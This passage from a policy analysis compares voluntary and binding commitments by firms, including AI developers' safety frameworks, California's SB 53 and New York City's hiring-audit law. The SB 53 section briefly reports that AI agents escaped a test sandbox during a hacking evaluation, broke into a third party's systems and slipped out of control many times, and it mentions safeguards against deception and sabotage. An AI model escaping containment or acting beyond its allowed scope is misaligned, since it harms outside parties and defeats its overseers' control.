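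Laverty and colleagues put these figures into a computer model of the population's health. They estimated that the deal had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If nothing changed, they estimated, it would cause another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025. According to the abstract published by the campaign group Action on Salt, they put the cost at about £160 million up to 2018 and £970 million if the deal continued until 2025.

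The slowdown is better established than its cause. Intake might have fallen more slowly after 2010 under any policy, and no closely matched population kept the old scheme for comparison. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the pharmacologist Alun Hughes called the assumption that the old trend would have continued "not implausible" but impossible to verify. Hughes also noted that the samples were fairly small and the surveys tested different people each time.

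The health estimates rest on further assumptions. Tom Sanders, a nutritionist who declared past work for food companies, thought the benefits looked extraordinarily high for such a modest change in salt intake, and doubted the link with stomach cancer. High blood pressure takes decades to develop, so a change in diet in 2011 might not cause many strokes by 2018. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* dates the deal to 2011–2015, so some of the estimated harm comes from years when it was no longer active. The estimates may be better read as the harm from losing the old scheme than as the harm from the deal itself.

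### Pledges that companies were already carrying out

In *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) compared companies' food pledges under the deal with the companies' plans and progress reports. They judged that 37% of the reported actions were clearly under way regardless of the deal, and another 37% possibly were. The deal seems more likely to have prompted the remaining quarter or so.

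The true share could be higher or lower, because Knai and colleagues found that the progress reports were of poor quality. The deal's looser monitoring made companies' actions harder to check. Under the old scheme, officials could check a company's products against a database, but under the deal researchers often had to work out from a company's own description what it had done and when. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis, examines why the deal had so little impact in all four of its fields.

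The proportion of pledged actions already under way is consistent with the slower fall in salt. Companies could carry out everything they had pledged and still do less than they would have done under the agency's targets. A government that judged the policy by counting kept pledges would have recorded a success.

### Whether easy reductions came first

Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that progress slows under any policy. Manufacturers first remove the salt that nobody can taste. Further cuts are harder because customers notice them and some foods need salt as a preservative. Sanders thought salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food.

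This may account for part of the slowdown after 2011. If it explained all of it, progress should have slowed gradually as each product approached its limit, with no particular change when the deal began. But it is hard to tell a gradual slowdown from a sudden one using surveys taken a few years apart. More frequent data on individual products could show whether companies slowed their salt cuts even in foods that still contained far more salt than competitors' versions.

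The same reply is less convincing for Responsible Care. Its members started out dirtier than similar firms, so they should have had more easy reductions left, and King and Lenox found that dirtier firms generally improved faster. Even after allowing for this, members improved more slowly than other firms. The reply could still hold if members reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, a possibility King and Lenox mention. Members would then only have looked dirtier, and might already have made the easy reductions.

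### How a pledge can spread useful methods

Some programmes probably taught companies methods they kept using. Hoang and colleagues estimate that, while 33/50 ran, participating plants adopted an average of about 0.6 more measures to stop pollution by the targeted chemicals at its source, such as changing raw materials or preventing leaks. The effect faded in later years, but a plant that has replaced a toxic solvent can keep the benefit without making further changes.

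Methods can also spread to firms that never signed. Responsible Care asked members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. If a member taught a small supplier to handle solvents better, the supplier's emissions would fall and the member would look worse by comparison. King and Lenox found that non-members improved faster after 1990, though they suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to firms outside the code. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which gave every chemical company a legal reason to cut emissions, even without training from a member.

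## Voluntary commitments by AI developers and an unenforced AI hiring law

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report the models' capabilities. The White House set up no monitoring or penalties. In the same month, a New York City law took effect that allows the city to fine employers who use automated hiring tools without a bias audit, but the city has hardly enforced it.

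### Scoring the White House commitments

Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it met the item. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team decided the rest.

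The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on making AI-generated audio and images traceable. Half of them received the points automatically because they made no such models, but the other eight still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, which can't be right. No company scored above two thirds, so the five that scored above zero could have raised the average to 21% at most.

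A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

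All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company selling a model wants customers to know its capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. This matches the adoption model's prediction that firms will do what is profitable when there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

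The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. The scores can't show whether this is right, because the study did not compare the companies with their own earlier conduct or with companies that never signed.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will judge whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if so. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

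METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty companies as having published a framework by December 2025. Six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks in *Silent Revision*. This 60 percent rate is not high, given that a company could keep its promise by publishing one document of its own design.

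Zhu also traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, that share falls to about 48%. Neither percentage measures whether the frameworks became stricter overall, because both give every change equal weight. A company could add ten reporting procedures and delete one promise to stop training a dangerous model.

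| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company's own account did not clearly identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
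| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Companies usually publish a changelog or blog post with a new version. Across the eight revisions with such an announcement, 64% of the changes could not be clearly identified from it, and weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had used AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace to illustrate one danger threshold. The new version removed the multiple and the dates, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

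The 64% figure depends on a strict reading, because for about half of those changes the company's account mentioned the general type of commitment that had changed. Only 30% of all changes went completely unmentioned. Zhu used AI models to classify the changes, and no second person checked the results independently. The models' classifications agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker and less well on how clearly the company had announced it, so the direction of the changes is the more reliable finding.

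### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers. An executive said in an interview quoted by Semafor that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

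The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. It also requires a list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". The company has kept revising the policy since, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4.

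Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist. Keeping the promise to pause, by contrast, could have lost Anthropic its place in the market, and the company withdrew the promise before facing that loss.

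Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company does little for safety if the others carry on. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. It says it had hoped that by the time its models became that capable, governments would see the dangers and help coordinate safeguards. The promise therefore relied partly on Anthropic expecting governments to act, and became less attractive when they did not. Car makers also did more as a law approached.

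KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Because Anthropic and these three companies all made such changes, competition is a more likely explanation than anything particular to Anthropic.

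### What changed when California made frameworks binding

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of these promises binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about whether they do. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Penalties can reach a million dollars per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

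The companies still decide what their frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That duty gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove any promise the company might fail to keep, much as European platforms cut back their disinformation commitments before the first audits.

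Zhu's figures don't yet show such an effect. In revisions completed before the law took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. The share of changes that companies did not clearly identify rose from 60% to 67%. These differences mean little because there were few revisions, but they give no sign that the duty to justify changes made companies more open about them. A company can explain in general terms why it changed its framework without listing what it removed.

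The Midas Project made the best-known allegation of a breach in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level to keep the model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

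OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed the model could not. It conceded that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Whoever is right, the dispute would have had no legal consequences under SB 53 a few weeks earlier. The dispute also shows how vague wording can protect a company even after its promise becomes binding.

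An incident in July exposed a larger gap in SB 53. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but KQED explains that this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack, but did so after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

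Public records don't show how many similar incidents other companies have kept quiet. In general, models that companies use only internally face little outside oversight. SB 53 and similar rules require private periodic reports, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose about such models.

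A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. In a letter to the state that year, OpenAI (2025) proposed treating companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. This is a common reason for firms to welcome binding law once they expect to do what it requires anyway.

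In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding information from investigators.

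No court has ruled on these claims. But if the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies could be liable for their public statements about safety even where no AI law requires the safeguards they describe. In the adoption model, that would raise l, the expected liability a company avoids by keeping a promise. It would also give companies another reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the law's definition, and California's experience suggests that the definition matters more than the deadline.

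### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could make a formally voluntary arrangement hard to refuse. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing and sharing the most advanced AI models. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that the government could not lawfully have created a licensing system without existing authority or a new law.

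However, the Commerce Department already had authority over exports. On 12 June, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it cut off public access altogether. The models returned on 1 July.

Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. On 8 July, the government reportedly permitted a broad launch.

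The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system. The timing supports both papers, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it was already showing the government its models and had other reasons to stay on good terms.

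A rough calculation shows how strong such a threat can be. Suppose a developer earns 10 million dollars a day from its newest model. A 19-day block, as long as Anthropic's, would cost it 190 million dollars. Even if the developer thinks that refusing a government request brings only a one-in-ten chance of a block, its expected loss is 19 million dollars. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is one million. The expected penalty, pF in the adoption model, is therefore far larger under the "voluntary" framework.

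The threat seems to have secured cooperation quickly, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty. The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Developers cannot easily plan for unpublished rules, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies them equally. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary and suggested that the company's quarrel with the administration over military uses of its models may have contributed.

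### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, imposes a legal duty but is weakly enforced. Employers may use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the tool and what evidence to collect.

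Few employers published audits or candidate notices under the hiring law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audits and for the notices that candidates should receive. They found audits at 18 employers (under 5%) and notices at 13.

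The 95% of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated hiring tool. Others may have used one but decided that the law did not cover it because a recruiter made the real decision, which employers judge for themselves. An employer might also have stopped using a tool after an audit with an embarrassing result. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could have any of these explanations or be a violation.

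The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. The rate would be 100% if 18 did and 9% if 200 did.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one potential violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same number of companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are only potential violations, but the large gap suggests that the department was missing most of them.

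The law's main weakness was that employers had almost no chance of being fined, so the expected penalty was close to zero even though the fines could be large. The law allows up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe almost $150,000, probably far more than an audit would cost.

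Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. If the department follows through, New York will offer an unusually good test of whether enforcement changes what firms do, because the same duty will have applied both with and without real enforcement.

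### Promises and unenforced duties compared

The 53% from the White House study and the 5% from New York are not comparable, so they are not evidence that promises work better than unenforced laws. The White House signatories were 16 well-known companies that had volunteered, and they earned points for things they would have done anyway. The 391 New York employers had not volunteered, and many may have had nothing to audit.

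The AI developers were also much easier to watch than the employers. Journalists and researchers compare the developers' frameworks line by line, and the Midas Project looked for a breach within days of a release. Almost nobody looks for a missing hiring audit at an ordinary employer, and a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used an AI tool. Outside pressure can partly make up for weak enforcement at a famous company, but most firms that use AI don't get that attention.

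In both cases, the firm helps determine its own legal duties. A developer writes the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, and an employer in New York decides whether its hiring tool is covered. Stricter enforcement alone would not solve this problem, because an inspector could punish employers that admit to using a covered tool without an audit but still miss those that wrongly decided their tools were not covered.

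It would help if New York required every large employer to publish either an audit or a declaration that it uses no covered tool, with its reasons. Publishing nothing would then be a violation that anyone could spot, and a false declaration would be riskier than publishing nothing is now. Zhu proposes a similar duty for developers, who would have to list every material change to a safety framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The EU's AI training duty requires no such public statement.

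## When encouragement kept a practice going and when it did not

Some firms kept a practice almost unchanged after a government stopped requiring it, while others dropped it within a few years. The table compares the main cases. Its ratings for visibility, cost, demand and threat are rough judgements. The results measure different things, so a high retention rate in one row can't be compared directly with a high score in another.

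| Practice | Change to the duty | Result | Visible to outsiders | Cost to the firm | Demand from customers or lenders | Threat of law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pay gap reports | Enforcement paused for a year | About 35–51% reported | High | Low | Low | High, as the duty remained | Weak |
| US due diligence on minerals | Part of the rule unenforced | About 94% reported doing it | High | Moderate | Moderate | High, as relief could end | Moderate |
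| UK quarterly statements | Repeal | Just over 90% continued | High | Low | High | Low | Fairly strong |
| Swedish small-company audits | Repeal | Under 50% of existing companies continued | Moderate | High for their size | Low | Low | Fairly strong |
| Quebec staff training | Repeal for mid-sized firms | About 84–88% continued | Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Fairly strong |
| German pay audits | None; encouraged from the start | 45% of firms asked, 43% of firms not asked | Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Weak |
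| EU car emissions | None; voluntary until 2009 | European makers delivered about three quarters of the promised cut | High | High | Moderate | High from 2007 | Moderate |
| EU hate speech code | None; voluntary from the start | Reviews within a day rose from 40% to 90%, then fell to 64% | High | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |
| Responsible Care | None; voluntary from the start | Fewer accidents, no less pollution | High for pollution | High | Low | Moderate | Fairly strong |
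| EPA's 33/50 programme | None; voluntary from the start | Participants cut releases by 51%, others by 38% | High | Varied | Low | Low | Moderate |
| England's salt targets | Voluntary scheme loosened | Yearly progress slowed by over 40% | Lower after 2011 | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| White House AI commitments | None; voluntary from the start | Average score of 53% | Mixed | Varied | Mixed | Moderate | Weak |
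| New York hiring audits | Duty hardly enforced | Audits found at under 5% of employers | Low | Moderate | Low | Already law | Weak |

There are too few cases to separate the possible explanations statistically, and some explanations overlap. British quarterly statements were inexpensive, visible and in demand, so almost any explanation fits the high rate at which firms kept publishing them. Cases where one factor was strong and another weak are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

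### Six possible explanations

Responsible Care is the best evidence that firms do what benefits them, since it seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Private benefit does not explain the quarterly statements well, because most of the companies had not thought them worth publishing before 2007, yet nearly all kept publishing them after repeal.

Public visibility seems to have helped salt reduction in England, where progress slowed after companies took over more of the monitoring from a public agency. But European car makers missed their target even though their figures were published every year. Publishing figures does little unless somebody acts on them, and for years customers and governments gave car makers little reason to worry about theirs.

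The idea that demand from lenders and outside owners keeps a practice going fits the Swedish audits best, since most of the companies that dropped them had neither. It fits staff training in Quebec worst, because the retention rate there was only a little below that of quarterly statements, even though customers rarely ask whether a print shop trains its staff. Training may therefore survive better than its low visibility suggests.

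The evidence on the threat of law is the most contradictory, since car makers did more as a law approached and platforms did less. The American facilities that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often under close inspection but less often after an explicit threat. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through, so relying on promises will work least well with the firms a regulator most needs to change.

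Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's sense of what it ought to do but cannot replace deterrent enforcement. They studied real firms, so their results are more relevant here than any laboratory experiment. But regulators choose which facilities to watch and threaten. If they mainly threatened facilities they distrusted, some of the apparent effect of the threats may come from that choice.

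Past spending helps keep a practice going only if it makes later years cheaper. This explains well why companies kept publishing quarterly statements, since they had already invested in the staff and systems to produce them. Swedish companies had paid auditors for decades, but about half still stopped, probably because an audit costs nearly as much in its twentieth year as in its first.

Government support is the hardest explanation to test. The best example of it is the EPA's publicity and certificates for 33/50 participants, though most of their cut in toxic releases would probably have happened anyway. Quebec's old training tax credit counts most against it, because the credit paid firms to train and had mixed results. None of these governments replaced a duty on firms with generous help and then measured what happened, so the idea behind the Commission's proposal for Article 4 remains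 largely untested.

### Keeping a practice and starting one

Most of the favorable figures come from firms that already had the practice. Encouragement alone had led only about 30% of the British companies to report quarterly, and Swedish companies founded after the reform were much less likely to have an auditor than older ones.

A high retention rate can therefore hide a slow decline. Suppose all 100 firms in an industry train their staff, and 90 continue after repeal, so a survey in the first year finds 90% retention. Each year 8% of firms close, whether they train or not, and new ones replace them. If 40% of the new firms train their staff, only about 62 firms in the industry will do so after ten years, even if none of the original 90 stops training while it remains open.

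American affirmative action provides evidence over a longer period about the lasting effects of a temporary duty. Under Executive Order 11246, federal contractors of a certain size had to write plans for closing racial gaps in their workforce and track their progress. Those that fell behind could lose the contract, according to the American Economic Association (2017). The duty no longer applied once a firm stopped being a contractor, so researchers could see what firms did afterward.

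Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, compared workplaces that came under an affirmative action duty and left it at different times. The black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the first five years, and continued to rise at a similar pace after the duty ended. Miller argues that the rise continued partly because employers had improved how they screened applicants. They would have gained nothing by returning to their old methods when the duty ended.

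Other researchers have found much smaller effects. The Richmond Fed describes an earlier study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus in which the duty raised the black share by less than 0.1 points, an effect that disappeared within as little as four years. Miller replies that Kurtulus compared current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors that were still improving, which would hide a lasting effect. This is a good objection, but it does not show that the duty always works. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a preliminary draft, found the same policy ineffective in recent decades. A duty may need to change what firms do before it can have any effect that lasts after it ends.

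Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied American law enforcement agencies that had to adopt affirmative action plans after discrimination lawsuits. Black employment at these agencies rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. It did not fall in the fifteen years after the plans ended, but it grew more slowly.

Part of that persistence is automatic, because an officer hired under a plan may stay for decades even if the department returns to its old hiring methods. Trained employees take their skills with them when they leave, and those skills can go out of date. A course on one AI system becomes much less useful when the firm replaces that system, so past investment probably does less to sustain AI training than it did to sustain hiring methods.

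Encouragement has a fair chance of keeping a practice going if firms already have it in place, can continue it cheaply, and either benefit from it or depend on someone who asks for it. It has a poor record of getting uninterested firms to start a practice, especially when the benefits go to other people. A definite target and an outside check seem to help, as in England's earlier salt scheme.

### Experiments on stated obligations

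Real cases rarely show whether firms respond to the law itself or to the penalties behind it. Economists have tried to separate the two effects with public good games, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a shared fund. Contributions make the group richer, but each player earns more by keeping the money and still receiving a share of what others contribute.

In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007), 108 students at the University of Siena played such a game in groups of six. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token put into the shared fund paid 0.3 tokens to every member. The instructions stated a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. There was a one-in-twelve chance of a check, after which a student lost 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for each one above it.

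These incentives were too weak to make obeying the rule profitable. A student who gave 16 tokens got 4.8 back from the fund, a net loss of 11.2, while giving nothing when the minimum was 16 carried an expected penalty of only 1.6. The gain from giving one more token was also the same under all three rules, so a purely selfish student would have given nothing under any of them.

| Stated minimum | Average contribution | What students expected others to give | Average contribution across fixed assumptions about others |
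|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 tokens | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 tokens | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

The demanding rule raised contributions by more than 80%, but the difference between a minimum of 4 and no minimum was small enough to be chance. Part of the effect came from expectations, because many people cooperate if they think others will. Students also said how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The last column shows that even with that average held fixed, they gave more when the rule asked for more.

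This suggests that the wording of a duty can matter even when enforcement is weak. If managers respond as the students did, they will do less under the new wording of Article 4 than they would have under the old one. But neither version specified a number, and it is harder for people to coordinate on a vague standard than on a rule that specifies 16 tokens out of 20.

The effect of a stated obligation may also fade. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008), students played repeatedly, and a stated minimum contribution slowed but did not stop the decline in contributions. Contributions recovered for a while when the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, and kept falling as before when they lowered it. The result of lowering the minimum is mildly reassuring about downgrades, but it also suggests that a weakly backed obligation may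 already be losing its effect when lawmakers soften it.

Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, found that a stated duty had a sizeable effect on contributions even without incentives. Adding incentives too weak to make compliance profitable helped keep contributions high. In these experiments, the stated duty and a modest penalty strengthened each other.

### Rules that people choose for themselves

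Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, studied a rule that told students to put all their points into their group's fund. The 102 students at the University of St. Gallen played anonymously in groups of three. A student who obeyed gave 20 points and got only 10 back, a loss of 10. The mild sanction for disobeying was 4 points and the severe one was 14, so only the severe sanction made obeying more profitable than disobeying. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 students and let the other 60 vote on them.

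| Rule | Contribution when imposed | When a majority accepted it | When a majority rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 30% | – | – |
| Mild sanction | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe sanction | 93% | 96% | 15% |

A mild sanction did not significantly raise students' contributions when it was imposed, but it worked much better when they had voted for it. Students decided what they would give under each possible result of the vote. Even those who voted against the sanction gave 68% if it passed and 23% if it failed, so the improvement did not come mainly from cooperative students voting yes and then contributing. Students seem to have taken the vote as a sign of what others would do, since they expected the other two to give about 25% if neither had voted yes and about 95% if both had.

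The weak effect of the imposed sanction is hard to reconcile with Galbiati and Vertova's results. The instructions may be one reason, since people may not realize they have a duty when a penalty looks like a charge. Tyran and Feld described the sanction neutrally, as a "deduction", whereas the students in Siena read that the rule required a minimum from each of them.

Voting does not always help. In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025), 309 participants in Brno decided how much of 1,000 Czech koruna, about 40 euros, to spend on cancelling carbon emission permits. They chose freely first, and then under a binding minimum. Whether a vote or a random draw set the minimum made no material difference. But the participants could only vote between two binding minimums, so their votes gave less information about whether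 others would obey.

The same experiment shows that a low standard can reduce how much people give. Participants gave an average of 344 koruna when free to choose, 320 under a minimum of 100, and 411 under a minimum of 300. The low minimum raised contributions from the few who had given almost nothing, but people who had been giving more than 100 cut back by more in total. Something similar may have happened when British quarterly reports became less detailed under the duty.

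### How far students can stand for firms

A stated duty with weak penalties is probably less effective in firms than in the laboratory experiments. Students in the experiments decided alone, within minutes and for small sums; those in Siena earned about 14 euros each. In a large firm, a manager who feels bound by the law still needs a training budget approved by colleagues who may not feel bound, and competitors may gain if the firm spends more than they do. Firms also employ lawyers to work out the minimum a rule requires.

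Some differences between firms and the experiments' participants could make encouragement work better for firms. A firm deals with the same inspectors and customers for years, so it has a reputation to protect, whereas the anonymous one-off games were designed to exclude reputation. Training also usually benefits the firm itself. The experiments probably apply best to small businesses whose owners make the decisions, or to the parts of a duty that mainly protect other people, such as job applicants.

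Even for individuals, behaviour in experiments is only loosely linked to behaviour outside them. Abraham and colleagues used real carbon permits partly because earlier research had found that what people give in abstract games only weakly predicts what they give to causes such as cutting emissions. The experiments are good evidence that an obligation can affect behaviour separately from its penalty, but they can't show what percentage of firms would stop training if a binding duty became an encouraged practice.

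The effect of voting is even harder to apply to AI firms, because firms don't vote on EU regulations. The closest equivalent is an industry writing its own code, and the chemical industry's code did not cut its members' pollution. However, that code had no fine, so it lacked the small but certain sanction that the students in Tyran and Feld's experiment had voted for.

### Whether sanctions crowd out goodwill

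Critics of binding duties argue that penalties can lead firms to act from fear of punishment instead of good motives. If they are right, a firm that once trained its staff out of a sense of responsibility may do only enough to avoid a fine once training becomes a duty, and repealing the duty will not restore the original motive.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under three dollars) at six randomly chosen centres for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force, and averaged nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. There was no such rise at the other four centres.

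Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before it was introduced, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might have refused to keep the child. In their account, parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was small, and they remembered this after the fine was removed.

These studies are serious evidence because they observed real behaviour and had comparison groups. But they involved only a handful of centres and a tiny fine that was certain to be charged. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would stop parents from being late. In an online survey, people who read about a similar fine said they would be late less often while it applied and return to their old habits once it ended. Survey answers about an imagined fine are weaker evidence than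 observed arrival times, but they are a reason not to assume that the Haifa result holds generally.

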